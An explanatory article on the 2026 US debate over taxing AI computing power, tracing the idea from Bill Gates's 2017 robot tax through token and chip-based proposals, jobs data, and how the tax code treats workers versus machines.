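# The compute tax on AI in the US economic debate of 2026

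## The May 2026 report and what a compute tax is

A compute tax is a levy on the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI). Some proposals would charge it on the chips and buildings that supply that power, others on each use of an AI model. The idea descends from the tax on robots that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, floated in 2017, and for years mostly specialists discussed it. It reached a general audience in the United States on May 6, 2026, when the Wall Street Journal published *What Is a ‘Compute Tax’ and Why Is the Idea Gaining Traction?*

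Compute is the processing that computer chips do to train or run AI systems. Engineers measure it in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or in operations. To train a model, chips process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's internal settings until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A company has to train a model before it can sell anything, and it pays for inference on every request. Most of this work happens in data centers, which are buildings full of networked chips with heavy power supplies and cooling. Hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that run data centers on the largest scale. Models read and write in tokens, which are small units of text or other data (a short English word is often a single token), and sellers usually set prices per million tokens.

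In public finance, a tax base is the thing or amount on which a government charges a tax, such as wages for a payroll tax or packs of cigarettes for a tobacco tax. Incidence means who ends up poorer because of a tax, regardless of who sends in the payment. If a data center operator pays $1 million in a new tax and recovers $700,000 by raising its prices, its customers bear 70 percent of the tax.

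### What the Journal reported

The Journal found a growing number of economists, investors and policy advocates taking the tax seriously, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). The most widely repeated comment came from Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia. Korinek told the paper that six months earlier the tax had been "something you would hear about only in very select circles". He added, "It really has become much more mainstream in the last three months."

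Korinek was noting that many people had begun to discuss the tax, and he does not campaign for it. In January, *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) had argued that governments will have to move the main burden of taxation away from labor as AI reduces the demand for it. But the two economists also compared taxing AI's basic infrastructure to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026) quotes Korinek as saying that the tax "would not really make a significant impact" on revenue.

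The Journal's clearest academic supporter of the tax was Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, though his support was fairly guarded. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel quotes him as calling the tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". Albrecht's version drops "to consider", which makes it sound more like an endorsement. Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate who has long campaigned for a universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone), was blunter. He told the Journal that the biggest AI companies pay far too little tax for the value they stand to absorb, and that any new money should go straight to ordinary people.

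Two other economists had doubts. Pascual Restrepo of Yale pointed out that drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection also run on AI, so a general tax on compute would make those more expensive too. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford said that the tax code already favors machines, because a company that replaces workers with them pays less in total taxes. He would rather fix that than add a new tax. Of the four economists, only Johnson spoke in favor of the tax, so the idea was "mainstream" in May 2026 in the sense that prominent people were arguing about it.

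A week before the Journal's article, Bloomberg's editorial *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) had already warned that new taxes on AI services and investments were gaining support. After May 6, the business press quickly took up the subject. Business Report's *Economists are starting to ask whether AI should be taxed* summarized the Journal's article as the story of a "once-fringe idea", and Journal reporter Katie Bindley explained the debate on the paper's podcast, in the episode *A New Tax for the AI Era*. MediaPost's *Will Advertisers Pay A Tax For Using AI?* (2026) cited Bindley as saying that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favored a version of the tax in 2021 but has since changed his mind.

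Much of the think-tank response was hostile. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington technology-policy institute, appeared on June 8, four days after Albrecht's essay.

### Who would send in the money

The Journal's article described two versions of the tax. In one, the companies that operate data centers pay. In the other, businesses and consumers pay according to how much AI processing they use, measured in tokens.

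If a law firm uses an AI service to summarize contracts, the company that owns the data center pays the tax under the operator version, perhaps based on the chips it has installed or the hours they run. The law firm isn't billed for the tax, but it may face higher prices. Under the user version, the firm's invoice includes a tax on the tokens it bought. The operator version also reaches more of the industry because it covers both training and inference, while the user version doesn't directly tax training, which uses many chips for months without producing tokens for sale.

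Writers disagree about what "compute tax" means, which explains some of the dispute over it. Albrecht, following Korinek and Lockwood, separates a tax on the stock of equipment from a tax on the flow of services it produces, and would not call the second a compute tax if it exempts business customers. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, reserve "compute tax" for a levy on the computing power that trains models and call a charge on each use a token tax. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* treats tokens as the most likely unit for a tax on computing itself, whether operators or users remit it. Who pays and what the government measures are separate choices. An operator could owe tax per chip, per chip-hour or per token, and an objection to one of these may not apply to another.

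A law could also charge both sides. An August report from the Chinese financial site 金融界, *突发！美国拟向AI巨头加税* (2026), describes a 0.5 percent levy proposed by US labor organizations, including the AFL-CIO federation and the Teamsters. It would fall on cloud companies with data centers above 20 megawatts and on firms that spend more than $10 million a year on cloud services and AI computing. The report predicts that the cloud companies would pass their share on by adding a surcharge to every million tokens, an example of tax incidence. By October the list of options was much longer. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts them by who pays: operators and cloud providers for taxes on data centers, AI companies and their business customers for a token tax, and employers for taxes on automation.

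### Three aims that pull apart

Some supporters of a compute tax want revenue to support displaced workers or to replace income and payroll taxes that may shrink. Others, including Johnson, want to slow automation. A third aim is to give the public a visible share of AI's gains so that voters will tolerate the technology and the data centers it needs. Gordon and Patel report that Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposed an excise tax on data centers "to help the communities and workers most impacted" as construction continues, which partly reflects this third aim.

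A hypothetical example shows how these aims differ. An insurer pays a claims clerk $60,000 a year, and an AI service could do the same work for $20,000. A 20 percent tax raises the cost of the AI to $24,000, so the insurer still replaces the clerk and the government collects $4,000. A 250 percent tax raises it to $70,000, so the insurer keeps the clerk and the government collects nothing from that job. If the government sets the tax at 20 percent and mails the $4,000 to households as an AI dividend, the clerk is still out of work and the budget gains nothing, but a few people who would have fought the next data center may accept it.

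Gordon and Patel argue that a tax that sharply cuts AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down. The warning is right but a little too simple. Employers differ, and at low rates a higher tax can both raise more revenue and keep a few more clerks in their jobs. The balance between the two aims depends on how strongly firms react, since the tax raises revenue from firms that keep buying AI at the higher price and slows automation when firms stop.

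### Jobs data in 2026

The tax gained ground mainly because people feared for office jobs. "AI is going to gut white-collar employment," Yang told the Journal, and Moneywise used the quote as its headline. By June, *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) was reporting public anger over AI-linked layoffs, as well as yard signs against data centers in the Philadelphia suburbs.

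Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) estimated that AI had cut monthly payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs over the past year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. The job-loss figure circulated widely that spring. The analysis scored occupations separately on how easily AI can replace workers and how much it helps them do more. According to Fortune (2026), substitution removed about 25,000 jobs a month and augmentation added back 9,000. Elsie Peng, who wrote the analysis, thought the true effect was probably smaller because the method does not fully count hiring to build data centers or the extra demand that comes from higher productivity.

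Sixteen thousand jobs a month comes to 192,000 over a year, which is tiny in a country with well over 150 million workers. It is still more than the 116,000 jobs that the whole economy added between December 2024 and December 2025, according to CEPR (2026), a Washington research center. But that year was unusual. The federal government was laying people off, and immigration had nearly stopped, so the country needed few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. By the spring of 2026, hiring had picked up to an average of 83,000 jobs a month and unemployment was falling. The compute tax gained support while the job market as a whole was improving, which suggests that people were reacting to what they expected AI to do, or to what was happening in particular occupations.

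Goldman's later estimates of job losses were no higher. According to *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the bank put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month at the end of May. The improvement came mainly from data center construction, which was adding roughly 9,000 jobs a month, and many of those jobs will end when construction does. Employers blamed AI for about 21,900 layoffs in April, the most in any month since Goldman began counting in 2023. In July the Miami Herald reported that Joseph Briggs, another of the bank's economists, put the drag at 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month.

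The best evidence of harm concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow employment since late 2022. They found no economy-wide displacement, but among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 11 percent by June 2026, while employment in less exposed occupations had grown about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Firms seem to be hiring fewer beginners, since departures have not risen to match the decline, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

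It is still unclear how much of this AI caused, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records do. The gap remained when they excluded technology firms and when they controlled for exposure to interest-rate increases. Contrary evidence comes from a 2026 study by Johnston and Makridis, which one of them describes in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung*. The study compared each local industry with the same industry in other states and found that both output and employment had risen more where the industry's work was more exposed to AI. Both findings can be true if exposed industries are growing and giving the new jobs to experienced people.

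In the most recent national figures, employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4.0 percent because the labor force had shrunk, by about 178,000 people in the month and by 1 million over the year. One economist quoted by Rainey sees the report as a sign of full employment, with employers unable to find workers. If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, unemployment should rise or, if discouraged workers gave up looking, the labor force should shrink. The November figures therefore don't rule out mass replacement, but they are weak evidence for it, since an economy with little immigration would produce similar figures.

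### Why the Treasury has a stake

AI's effect on jobs also raises a concern about tax revenue. Reason Foundation notes that individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than three quarters of US tax revenue. Wages are the largest source of that money, though the individual income tax also applies to dividends, capital gains and the profits of many private businesses. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of machines, the government loses revenue from taxes on wages and recovers only some of it, because it taxes capital income more lightly.

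Supporters of a new tax often say that this shift has already begun and point to a falling labor share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. Michel, whose essay the libertarian Cato Institute also published, rejects the whole account, including the claim that the tax code undertaxes capital. The dispute is hard to settle partly because the measured labor share depends on how one treats the earnings of the self-employed and the wear on equipment. Wages were certainly weak at the end of 2026. Rainey reports that they grew 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, so an average hour of work bought less than it had a year before. Whether labor's share also fell depends on what happened to output.

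Even a large shift toward capital might not hurt the budget in the way supporters fear. Gordon and Patel describe a working paper by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, who modeled several paths for AI, from broadly shared growth to mass displacement. In every one, AI lowers projected federal debt three decades from now by 39 to 49 percentage points of gross domestic product (GDP). The largest reduction comes in the scenario where workers lose their jobs and the gains go to those at the top. Debt still rises from 101 percent of GDP to about 126 percent in the best case, compared with a projected 175 percent without the AI gains. If the government taxed the new capital income at ordinary rates, debt would end up below its present share of GDP.

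## From the robot tax of 2017 to the compute tax of 2026

The worry that machines will shrink the tax base is older than the current AI boom. In February 2017, Bill Gates told Quartz, a business news site, that if a robot takes over a factory job, the government should tax the robot at about the same level as the worker it replaces. His example was a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work (Delaney, 2017, *Bill Gates*). The government collects income tax and Social Security tax on that worker's pay, and loses both when a robot takes the job.

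When a robot replaces a worker earning $50,000, the government loses $7,650 a year in Social Security and Medicare taxes, half paid by the employer and half by the worker, in addition to any income tax. Gates did not name a rate, but Fortune (2017) interpreted his proposal as a tax equal to everything the business and the worker had been paying.

Gates wanted the tax to replace lost income tax and slow the adoption of robots. When Delaney asked whether a tax could avoid discouraging innovation, Gates said governments should be willing to slow adoption "somewhat" while they worked out which communities were suffering most and which retraining programs helped. He thought they would need that time because he expected machines to take over warehouse work, driving and room cleaning within 20 years, all at roughly the same time. He also thought a tax was a better response to public fear than a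 ban.

The money would help move people into work that machines do badly. Gates mentioned caring for the elderly, teaching smaller classes and helping children with special needs, all of which were short of staff. He wanted government to run this because he doubted businesses would use the freed labor to help people with low incomes.

### The reception in 2017

The European Parliament had already rejected a similar tax when the interview appeared. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, had written a report on legal rules for robots, mostly about who should pay when a robot causes damage. A proposal to tax robot owners and spend the money on displaced workers came up alongside it. In the debate on February 15, recorded in the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017), Delvaux said nobody could predict whether robots would destroy more jobs than they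 created. She asked for a reasoned discussion of a universal income and new ways to fund it. Kaja Kallas, who later became prime minister of Estonia, said a robot tax would "simply kill innovation" and send Europe's engineers elsewhere.

The next day the members rejected the tax, as Insurance Journal (2017) reported, but adopted the rest of the resolution by 396 votes to 123. The resolution was only a recommendation to the European Commission, so it could not have imposed the tax even if the members had approved it. According to New Atlas, Delvaux told reporters that her opponents had refused an "open-minded and forward-looking debate". The robot makers' federation welcomed the result.

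South Korea came closer to acting, but its so-called robot tax was only a reduction in a tax break for automation. Companies could subtract 3 to 7 percent of their spending on automation equipment from their corporate tax. In August 2017 the government proposed cutting that rate by up to 2 percentage points, so a firm that spent 1 billion won at the top rate would save 50 million won instead of 70 million. Yoon (2017), in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*, presented the cut as a possible way to slow automation, but quoted an industry source who conceded that it was "not about a direct tax on robots". The tax break was due to expire at the end of 2017, and the same proposal extended it to the end of 2019, which favored automation more than letting it lapse would have.

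Jane Kim, a city supervisor in San Francisco, took the idea from the Quartz interview and began consulting technology leaders and labor groups about a local version. CBS News reported that Michael Lind of the New America think tank also supported taxing robot producers. Instead of retraining displaced workers, he preferred to let a 54-year-old truck driver, for example, claim existing government benefits early.

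The most influential reply came from Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary who usually agreed with Gates. In *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*, Summers (2017) asked the reader to imagine 50 people who can build robots that do the work of 100. A high enough tax would stop them from building the robots. Summers preferred to let them build the robots, tax the extra output and compensate the workers who lost their jobs. He called Gates's plan something close to "protectionism against progress", since economists make the same argument for letting in cheap imports. He added that inventors capture only a small part of the benefit they create, so there is as good a case for subsidizing new machines as for taxing them, and that a tax might drive production abroad.

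The argument about output is strong if the government compensates displaced workers. Summers wanted better retraining, wage subsidies for the hardest-hit groups, infrastructure spending and perhaps direct public employment, all of which the government has to enact and fund. If it doesn't, the displaced workers are worse off than they would have been with the tax, however large the economy becomes.

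Some of the criticism depended on how robots were affecting work at the time, so it might not apply if new data showed different effects. In 2017, Robert Seamans of New York University called the tax bad policy "based on the data we currently have" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*). He argued that where robots complement workers, taxing them would reduce hiring and wage growth.

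### What counts as a robot

Summers's first objection was that nobody could say what the tax applied to. He asked why Gates had singled out robots when airport check-in kiosks, word processors and mobile banking also save labor, as do vaccines, which eliminate jobs in medicine by preventing disease. In April he added dishwashers and electricity, in Marketplace's *Former Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers says taxing robots makes no sense* (2017). He doubted that experts could distinguish technology that replaces workers from technology that makes them more productive, and doubted even more that the Internal Revenue Service could do it on a tax return. Gates had run into the same problem while listing forms of automation for Quartz, when he asked "what do you call that?" about the self-ordering screen in a restaurant.

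If a law defined robots by their physical form, for example as programmable machines with moving parts, it would cover welding arms but not ordering screens or bookkeeping software. Companies would then have a reason to buy whatever fell just outside the definition.

The alternative is to define a robot by its effect, as any machine that does a job a person used to do. This is closer to what Gates meant, but it requires a tax inspector to know what the company would have done without the machine. Suppose a warehouse installs ten machines, lays off six people and hires four technicians a year later. It is unclear how many workers' taxes the warehouse should owe, or for how many years. A competitor that opens with the same machines has never laid anyone off and might owe nothing.

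Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, compared seven taxes meant to put human and automated labor on an equal footing. They gave low marks for auditability to a levy triggered by layoffs and to a rule denying tax deductions for automation equipment. The difficulty of defining what to tax probably didn't defeat the tax in the European Parliament, where Kallas talked about innovation, but it left supporters elsewhere without a workable bill. The Korean government avoided the problem by trimming an existing tax break.

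### Whether computing power is easier to define

By 2026 much of the automation that people feared was software, such as language models that process insurance claims. A tax on physical robots would miss this software, but a tax could apply to what companies spend on the chips it needs.

A tax authority can measure computing without asking whether any worker lost a job. According to Irwin and colleagues, the hyperscalers already record how much computing their customers use and whether it is for training or inference, and AI companies already bill by the token. Irwin and colleagues therefore rate both a tax on tokens and a tax on floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform, highly for auditability.

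Those marks are the researchers' own judgments, and they are less confident in their detailed discussion. Only the company running a model can see everything it generates, including hidden reasoning that customers never read. A dishonest company could overstate how much the model generates to its customers and understate it to the tax office. Irwin and colleagues describe reliable outside checks as an unsolved problem, so for now auditors would need access to the models' inner workings. Companies would resist that because it would expose their trade secrets.

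A token is also a less consistent unit than a liter of gasoline. Each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and two tokenizers can cut the same sentence into different numbers of pieces. The count also varies by language. Under a flat tax per token, a company could lower its tax by redesigning its tokens to hold more text. Representative Greg Casar of Texas tried to close this loophole in a bill he proposed in August 2026. It would charge either a tax on tokens or a tax on AI revenue, whichever is higher, he said in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*.

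A tax on operations doesn't depend on the tokenizer, but it tracks economic value poorly. Irwin and colleagues imagine a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. Its owner then halves the number of operations needed to produce those tokens. The model still does the same work and displaces the same programmer, but the tax falls by half. A government that wanted steady revenue would have to keep raising the rate as engineers made their models more efficient.

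The largest gap in a compute tax is computing that never passes through a cloud company or an AI seller. A business can download a free model and run it on its own machines, which leaves no invoice to tax. The Michael Dukakis Institute raised this objection to Gates's 2026 proposal, arguing that the tax would have to apply to hardware or some other layer that inspectors can verify. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips and monitoring built into the chips themselves, both of which are still research topics. A tax on chip sales would be a simpler way to cover private machines, but it would not depend on how much they are used.

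Computing power is easier to measure than robots, mainly because its use is already metered. But the meters show only quantity, so Restrepo's objection about drug discovery still applies. A legislature willing to tax every use alike has a workable tax base. If it wants to spare drug companies, it has to sort uses of AI by purpose, which requires the distinction that Summers said nobody could draw.

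### From Sanders's report to Gates's essay

The vocabulary changed during 2025. By September, a contributor to The Korea Times (2025) was arguing against "robot or token taxes" as though they were one policy, and wanted South Korea to restore its investment tax credit instead.

On October 6, 2025, the Senate HELP Committee minority staff, under Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, brought the robot tax back into US politics with *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*. The report estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years, including 89 percent of fast food and counter jobs, 64 percent of accountants' jobs and 40 percent of registered nurses' jobs. The staff got these numbers by giving ChatGPT the federal government's descriptions of occupations and asking it which tasks machines could do. They acknowledged the "inherent limitations of ChatGPT"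 and called the result one potential future. Even that description is generous, because a chatbot's opinion about which tasks a machine could perform is weak evidence of what employers will buy or what new jobs may appear.

The tax itself gets much less space. The summary calls for a robot tax on large corporations to help workers harmed by AI, and a later passage describes it as a "direct excise tax" on AI and automation. Sanders's staff kept the 2017 name and extended it to software, but didn't set a rate or explain how to determine which technologies would be taxed. They were more specific about a companion measure, which would end companies' rapid write-offs on equipment. They said it would raise around $1.5 trillion over ten years, a figure they took from sources published between 2018 and 2020.

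Eight days later Anthropic, a leading AI company, published *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), which gathered nine groups of policy ideas from economists and other researchers. The sixth was "taxes on compute or token generation". It came from Korinek and Lockwood, who had proposed studying taxes on tokens, robots, robot services and digital services. Korinek sits on Anthropic's council of economic advisers. Anthropic said the ideas were not necessarily its own positions, but that this kind of tax deserved serious study even though it would reduce the company's revenue and profits.

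Anthropic listed the compute tax under moderate scenarios, in which AI measurably lowers wages and many people lose their jobs. That placement fits a tax on tokens sold to the public, but Korinek and Lockwood's case for taxing hardware applies to a much stranger economy, in which AI systems themselves have become major consumers of resources. Readers who saw the two taxes under one heading could easily conclude that the economists wanted a compute tax soon. Their Brookings essay, which made the comparison with steel, also criticized robot taxes.

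In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, written for the Tax Foundation, Muresianu responded to both Sanders and the economists. He compared their proposals to a tax designed to slow down railroads in the 19th century or inventory software in the 1980s. This was the same objection as Summers's "why robots?", and a better way to measure what is taxed does not answer it.

Gates returned to the subject on August 26, 2026, in *Guest essay*, a long essay on the dangers of AI, where he wrote, "I believe we should tax AI tokens and robots." He now put more weight on a bias in the tax code, under which an employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually deduct the cost of a robot right away. The tax had much the same two purposes as before, to slow the move away from human labor "a little" and to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. In an interview quoted by The Next Web's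 *Bill Gates proposes 'Human Reserved' jobs and a tax on AI tokens*, he described a bigger change to the tax system than any in his lifetime.

"A little" may be about right. Gates worries about the $20-an-hour worker who loses a job to a $10-an-hour robot. With the employer's share of payroll tax, that worker costs about $21.50 an hour. Charging both halves of the payroll tax on the worker's old wage to the robot would raise its cost to about $13. Adding the worker's income tax would still leave the robot much cheaper. A tax that treats robots and workers equally, as Gates proposed in 2017, would save jobs only where the robot is barely cheaper than the worker.

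In a new answer to the economists, Gates accepted that the tax is not "optimally efficient" but said critics overlook what work is worth to people and to society, and that a country made rich by AI can afford some waste to keep people employed. This responds directly to Summers, whose plan to compensate the losers assumes that money can make up for a lost job. Gates also wanted to exempt purely beneficial uses, such as cheaper medicine and education, but offered no method for identifying them. That could be difficult, since a hospital that replaces its billing clerks with AI may also be making medicine cheaper.

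By then, 71 percent of US adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 percent in 2024, according to Pew Research findings reported by Pringle. Many in the technology industry still disliked the idea of taxing robots or AI. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, wrote in GeekWire that Gates was right about the problem but mostly wrong about the solution. According to Fortune (2026), Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also opposed taxing robots and tokens, although he was "perfectly fine" with proposals to tax the very rich more heavily.

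## How the tax code treats workers and machines, and John Arnold's proposed shift

John Arnold would use the money from a compute tax to cut taxes on work, whereas Gates wanted to spend the proceeds of a token tax on retraining. Arnold, a billionaire who made his fortune trading natural gas, now runs the philanthropy Arnold Ventures with his wife, Laura. He made the proposal on X on April 27, 2026, nine days before the Journal's article appeared. According to Ginn's *Don't Tax Capital—Or Compute*, Arnold argued that the way to limit a coming backlash against AI is to shift taxes from labor to compute, so that average voters benefit more from it.

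The argument for the plan is mainly political. Most people own little or no stock in AI companies, and if AI makes insurance slightly cheaper, few customers will credit data centers. They are more likely to notice a bigger paycheck. The plan doesn't depend on the tax slowing automation.

Other wealthy people in the industry worried about the same backlash. In January, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged billionaires to support a good version of higher taxes on AI wealth, warning that they would otherwise get "a bad version designed by a mob", according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Bunn and Muresiano (2026) report with disapproval that Altman and the investor Vinod Khosla called for drastic tax cuts for workers.

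### $100,000 for a worker or for servers

Suppose a firm has $100,000 to spend on processing invoices. It can hire a clerk or buy servers that run an AI model.

If the firm hires the clerk, the $100,000 covers a salary of about $92,900 and the employer's payroll tax of 7.65 percent, about $7,100. The clerk pays another $7,100 in payroll tax and about $9,300 in income tax, at the average rate of roughly 10 percent that *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) uses for most earners. The clerk takes home $76,500 and the government collects $23,500. If the clerk's work brings in exactly $100,000, the firm owes no corporate income tax on it, because the salary and the firm's share of the payroll tax are deductible.

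The firm can also deduct the cost of the servers. It would ordinarily do so over several years, but bonus depreciation lets it deduct the full cost in the year of purchase. This raises the present value of the deductions on every $100 of computers by about $10, according to *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (Brosy 2025), a Tax Policy Center report that Arnold Ventures partly funded. On $100,000 of servers, the extra $10,000 of deductions saves the firm about $2,100 at the 21 percent corporate rate. Bonus depreciation therefore lets the firm deduct servers as quickly as wages, and the saving is much smaller than the payroll tax on the clerk.

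The servers also have to earn a return for investors. The normal return is the profit needed to make an investment worthwhile, and rent is any profit above that. Suppose investors require 6 percent, and the servers bring in $106,000 over a year and then wear out. The deduction saves the firm $21,000 in tax at the start, cutting the servers' cost to $79,000. A year later the firm pays 21 percent of the $106,000 in tax and keeps $83,740, which is exactly 6 percent more than $79,000. The Treasury has in effect paid 21 percent of the price and received 21 percent of the proceeds, so the tax doesn't reduce the normal return. Brosy also puts the firm-level tax rate on such an investment at zero when shareholders supply the money. The shareholders may owe tax on their gain, about $700 at the 15 percent average rate that Acemoglu and colleagues estimate.

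If the firm borrows the $79,000 instead, it pays $4,740 in interest and deducts that too, which saves it about $1,000 in tax. An investment that would only break even without taxes now makes a profit at the Treasury's expense. The Treasury recovers about $800 on average by taxing the lender's interest income, or nothing if the lender is a tax-exempt pension fund.

| Tax on $100,000 of spending | Clerk | Servers, shareholders' money | Servers, borrowed money |
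|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax | $14,200 | $0 | $0 |
| Corporate tax, after deductions | $0 | $0 | −$1,000 |
| Personal tax on pay, gains or interest | $9,300 | $700 | $800 |
| Total | $23,500 | $700 | −$200 |

The table overstates the gap in two ways. Part of the price of a server goes to the chip maker's employees and shareholders, who pay tax on it, although much of the manufacturing happens abroad. Paying payroll tax also increases the clerk's later Social Security pension, so some of it works more like a compulsory contribution than a tax.

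The debt subsidy is also limited, because a company can generally deduct net interest only up to 30 percent of its earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. Brosy estimates that debt-financed corporate investment of all kinds faces an average tax rate of 8.8 percent in 2026, counting the taxes that investors pay. That average reflects the firms that hit the limit, and the rate is minus 3.5 percent for firms that can deduct all their interest. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy*, from November 2026, warns that the subsidy encourages companies to borrow for AI data centers and adds to financial risk.

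### The 2020 estimates and the 2025 tax law

Acemoglu and colleagues produced the best-known measurement of the gap between taxes on workers and machines. They put the effective tax rate on labor at 25.5 percent, or as much as 33.5 percent after counting the public benefits that people lose when they work. The rate on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the tax law of 2017. More generous write-offs account for about half of the fall up to 2017.

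The labor rate is a share of everything the employer pays, while the capital rate is a share of the investor's return after wear and tear, which is a much smaller sum. In the example, even a 25 percent tax on the servers' 6 percent return would come to about $1,500.

The 5 percent figure reflects the law in 2018. From 2023, bonus depreciation shrank by 20 percentage points a year, and it was due to disappear in 2027. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 permanently restored it in full for equipment bought from January 20 of that year, at a cost of about $363 billion over ten years. The act also loosened the limit on interest deductions. Since 2022, that limit had been based on earnings after depreciation, which made it tighter for firms with a lot of equipment. Brosy calculates that the act cut the average tax rate on new corporate equipment by 8.4 percentage points and returned rates on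 investment overall to roughly their 2018 level. If 5 percent was right in 2018, it is probably close to right again for servers. Owners must still deduct the cost of data center buildings over 39 years.

Eric Zwick, an economist who has studied bonus depreciation, questioned the 5 percent estimate in a comment published with Acemoglu and colleagues' paper. He pointed out that bonus depreciation moves deductions forward without adding to them, so it is worth little when interest rates are low. He also suspected that the estimate relied too much on annual tax receipts, which fall in the years when firms take their deductions early and recover later. He cited studies in which firms that bought more equipment because of bonus depreciation also paid more in total wages, while employment held steady or rose. One study found that such firms hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. These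 studies predate AI models that can do a clerk's job, so they can't establish what the same tax break does now.

The paper's estimate of how much a neutral tax system would raise employment is even less reliable. Acemoglu and colleagues put the increase at 6.5 percent in the draft they presented in March 2020, but at 4.02 percent in the published version.

Restrepo, one of the three economists, also told the Journal that a general compute tax would burden drug discovery. That is consistent with the paper, which favors taxing only the automation of tasks that people still do relatively well, in some cases combined with lower taxes on other machines. Lawrence Katz, the other economist whose comment appeared with the paper, doubted that a tax authority could identify those tasks.

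### Michel's case that capital is not undertaxed

Michel argues that because companies deduct wages in the year they pay them, an immediate deduction for equipment is equal treatment, not a subsidy. The example supports this for the corporate tax: the company deducts $100,000 for either the clerk or the servers, and without bonus depreciation, buying the servers would leave it about $2,100 worse off. Research salaries were an exception from 2022 through 2024, when companies had to spread the deduction over five years. The 2025 law ended that requirement.

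Even when the firm's deductions are equal, total taxes can still differ, because the clerk's whole salary is taxable but the servers' owners are taxed only on their return. Congress's Joint Economic Committee, which welcomed the 2025 law, wrote that the law had "tilted after-tax returns toward R&D, investment, and startups".

Michel accepts that the employer's payroll tax is a real difference between the tax treatment of workers and machines, but says economists generally expect workers to bear it through lower pay. If they do, the tax doesn't affect whether a firm spends $100,000 on a clerk or on servers.

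Michel also compares tax rates on labor and investment. The Treasury puts the average federal tax on labor at 17 percent, and the top rate is 40.8 percent. A corporation pays 21 percent on its profits and its shareholders pay up to 23.8 percent on the rest, for a combined top rate of about 40 percent. Average rates on investment mostly fall between the mid-20s and the mid-30s.

Those averages include rent, which is taxed. If the servers brought in $150,000 instead of $106,000, the firm would owe 21 percent of the extra $44,000, about $9,200, and its shareholders would owe tax on what was left. Acemoglu and colleagues measured the tax on an investment that only just pays for itself. The government can therefore collect a lot from a very profitable AI company and almost nothing from the next rack of servers that an insurer buys to replace a clerk. Michel is right that capital as a whole is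 taxed substantially, but the lower number is the relevant one for the decision to automate one more job.

He blames the low estimate mostly on a failure to account for timing, a criticism similar to Zwick's. That failure could distort the corporate rate that Acemoglu and colleagues inferred from tax receipts. But correcting the rate would not raise the estimate for the years after 2017, because when a firm can deduct the full price at once, the corporate rate cancels out for equipment that shareholders finance, as in the example.

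Michel and the three economists also disagree about whether labor's share of income has fallen. He finds that labor's share of net national income is close to its long-run average of 69 percent. They report a fall from 63 to 56 percent between 1980 and 2017, measured for private nonfarm businesses without deducting for worn-out equipment. The choice of measure does not affect the tax gap in the example.

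### Closing the gap directly

Brynjolfsson would rather fix the gap in how the tax code treats workers and machines than add a new tax. Albrecht agrees and calls this the sharpest point in the debate.

One way to narrow the gap is to raise taxes on machines of every kind. Acemoglu told Brookings in 2020 that he preferred this approach because it removes an artificial incentive and leaves decisions about automation to private firms. But most of the $23,500 gap would remain. Ending bonus depreciation would cost the buyer of the servers about $2,100, and ending the interest deduction would cost perhaps $1,000 for each year of borrowing.

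The rest of the gap can close only if taxes on work come down, and the government would have to replace the lost revenue. Arnold at least identifies a source for it. His proposal is closer to Brynjolfsson's than is usually assumed, since both would lower the tax on work relative to the tax on machines. But a compute tax would fall on AI servers and not on welding robots or forklifts, so it would create a new gap in how the tax code treats different kinds of machines.

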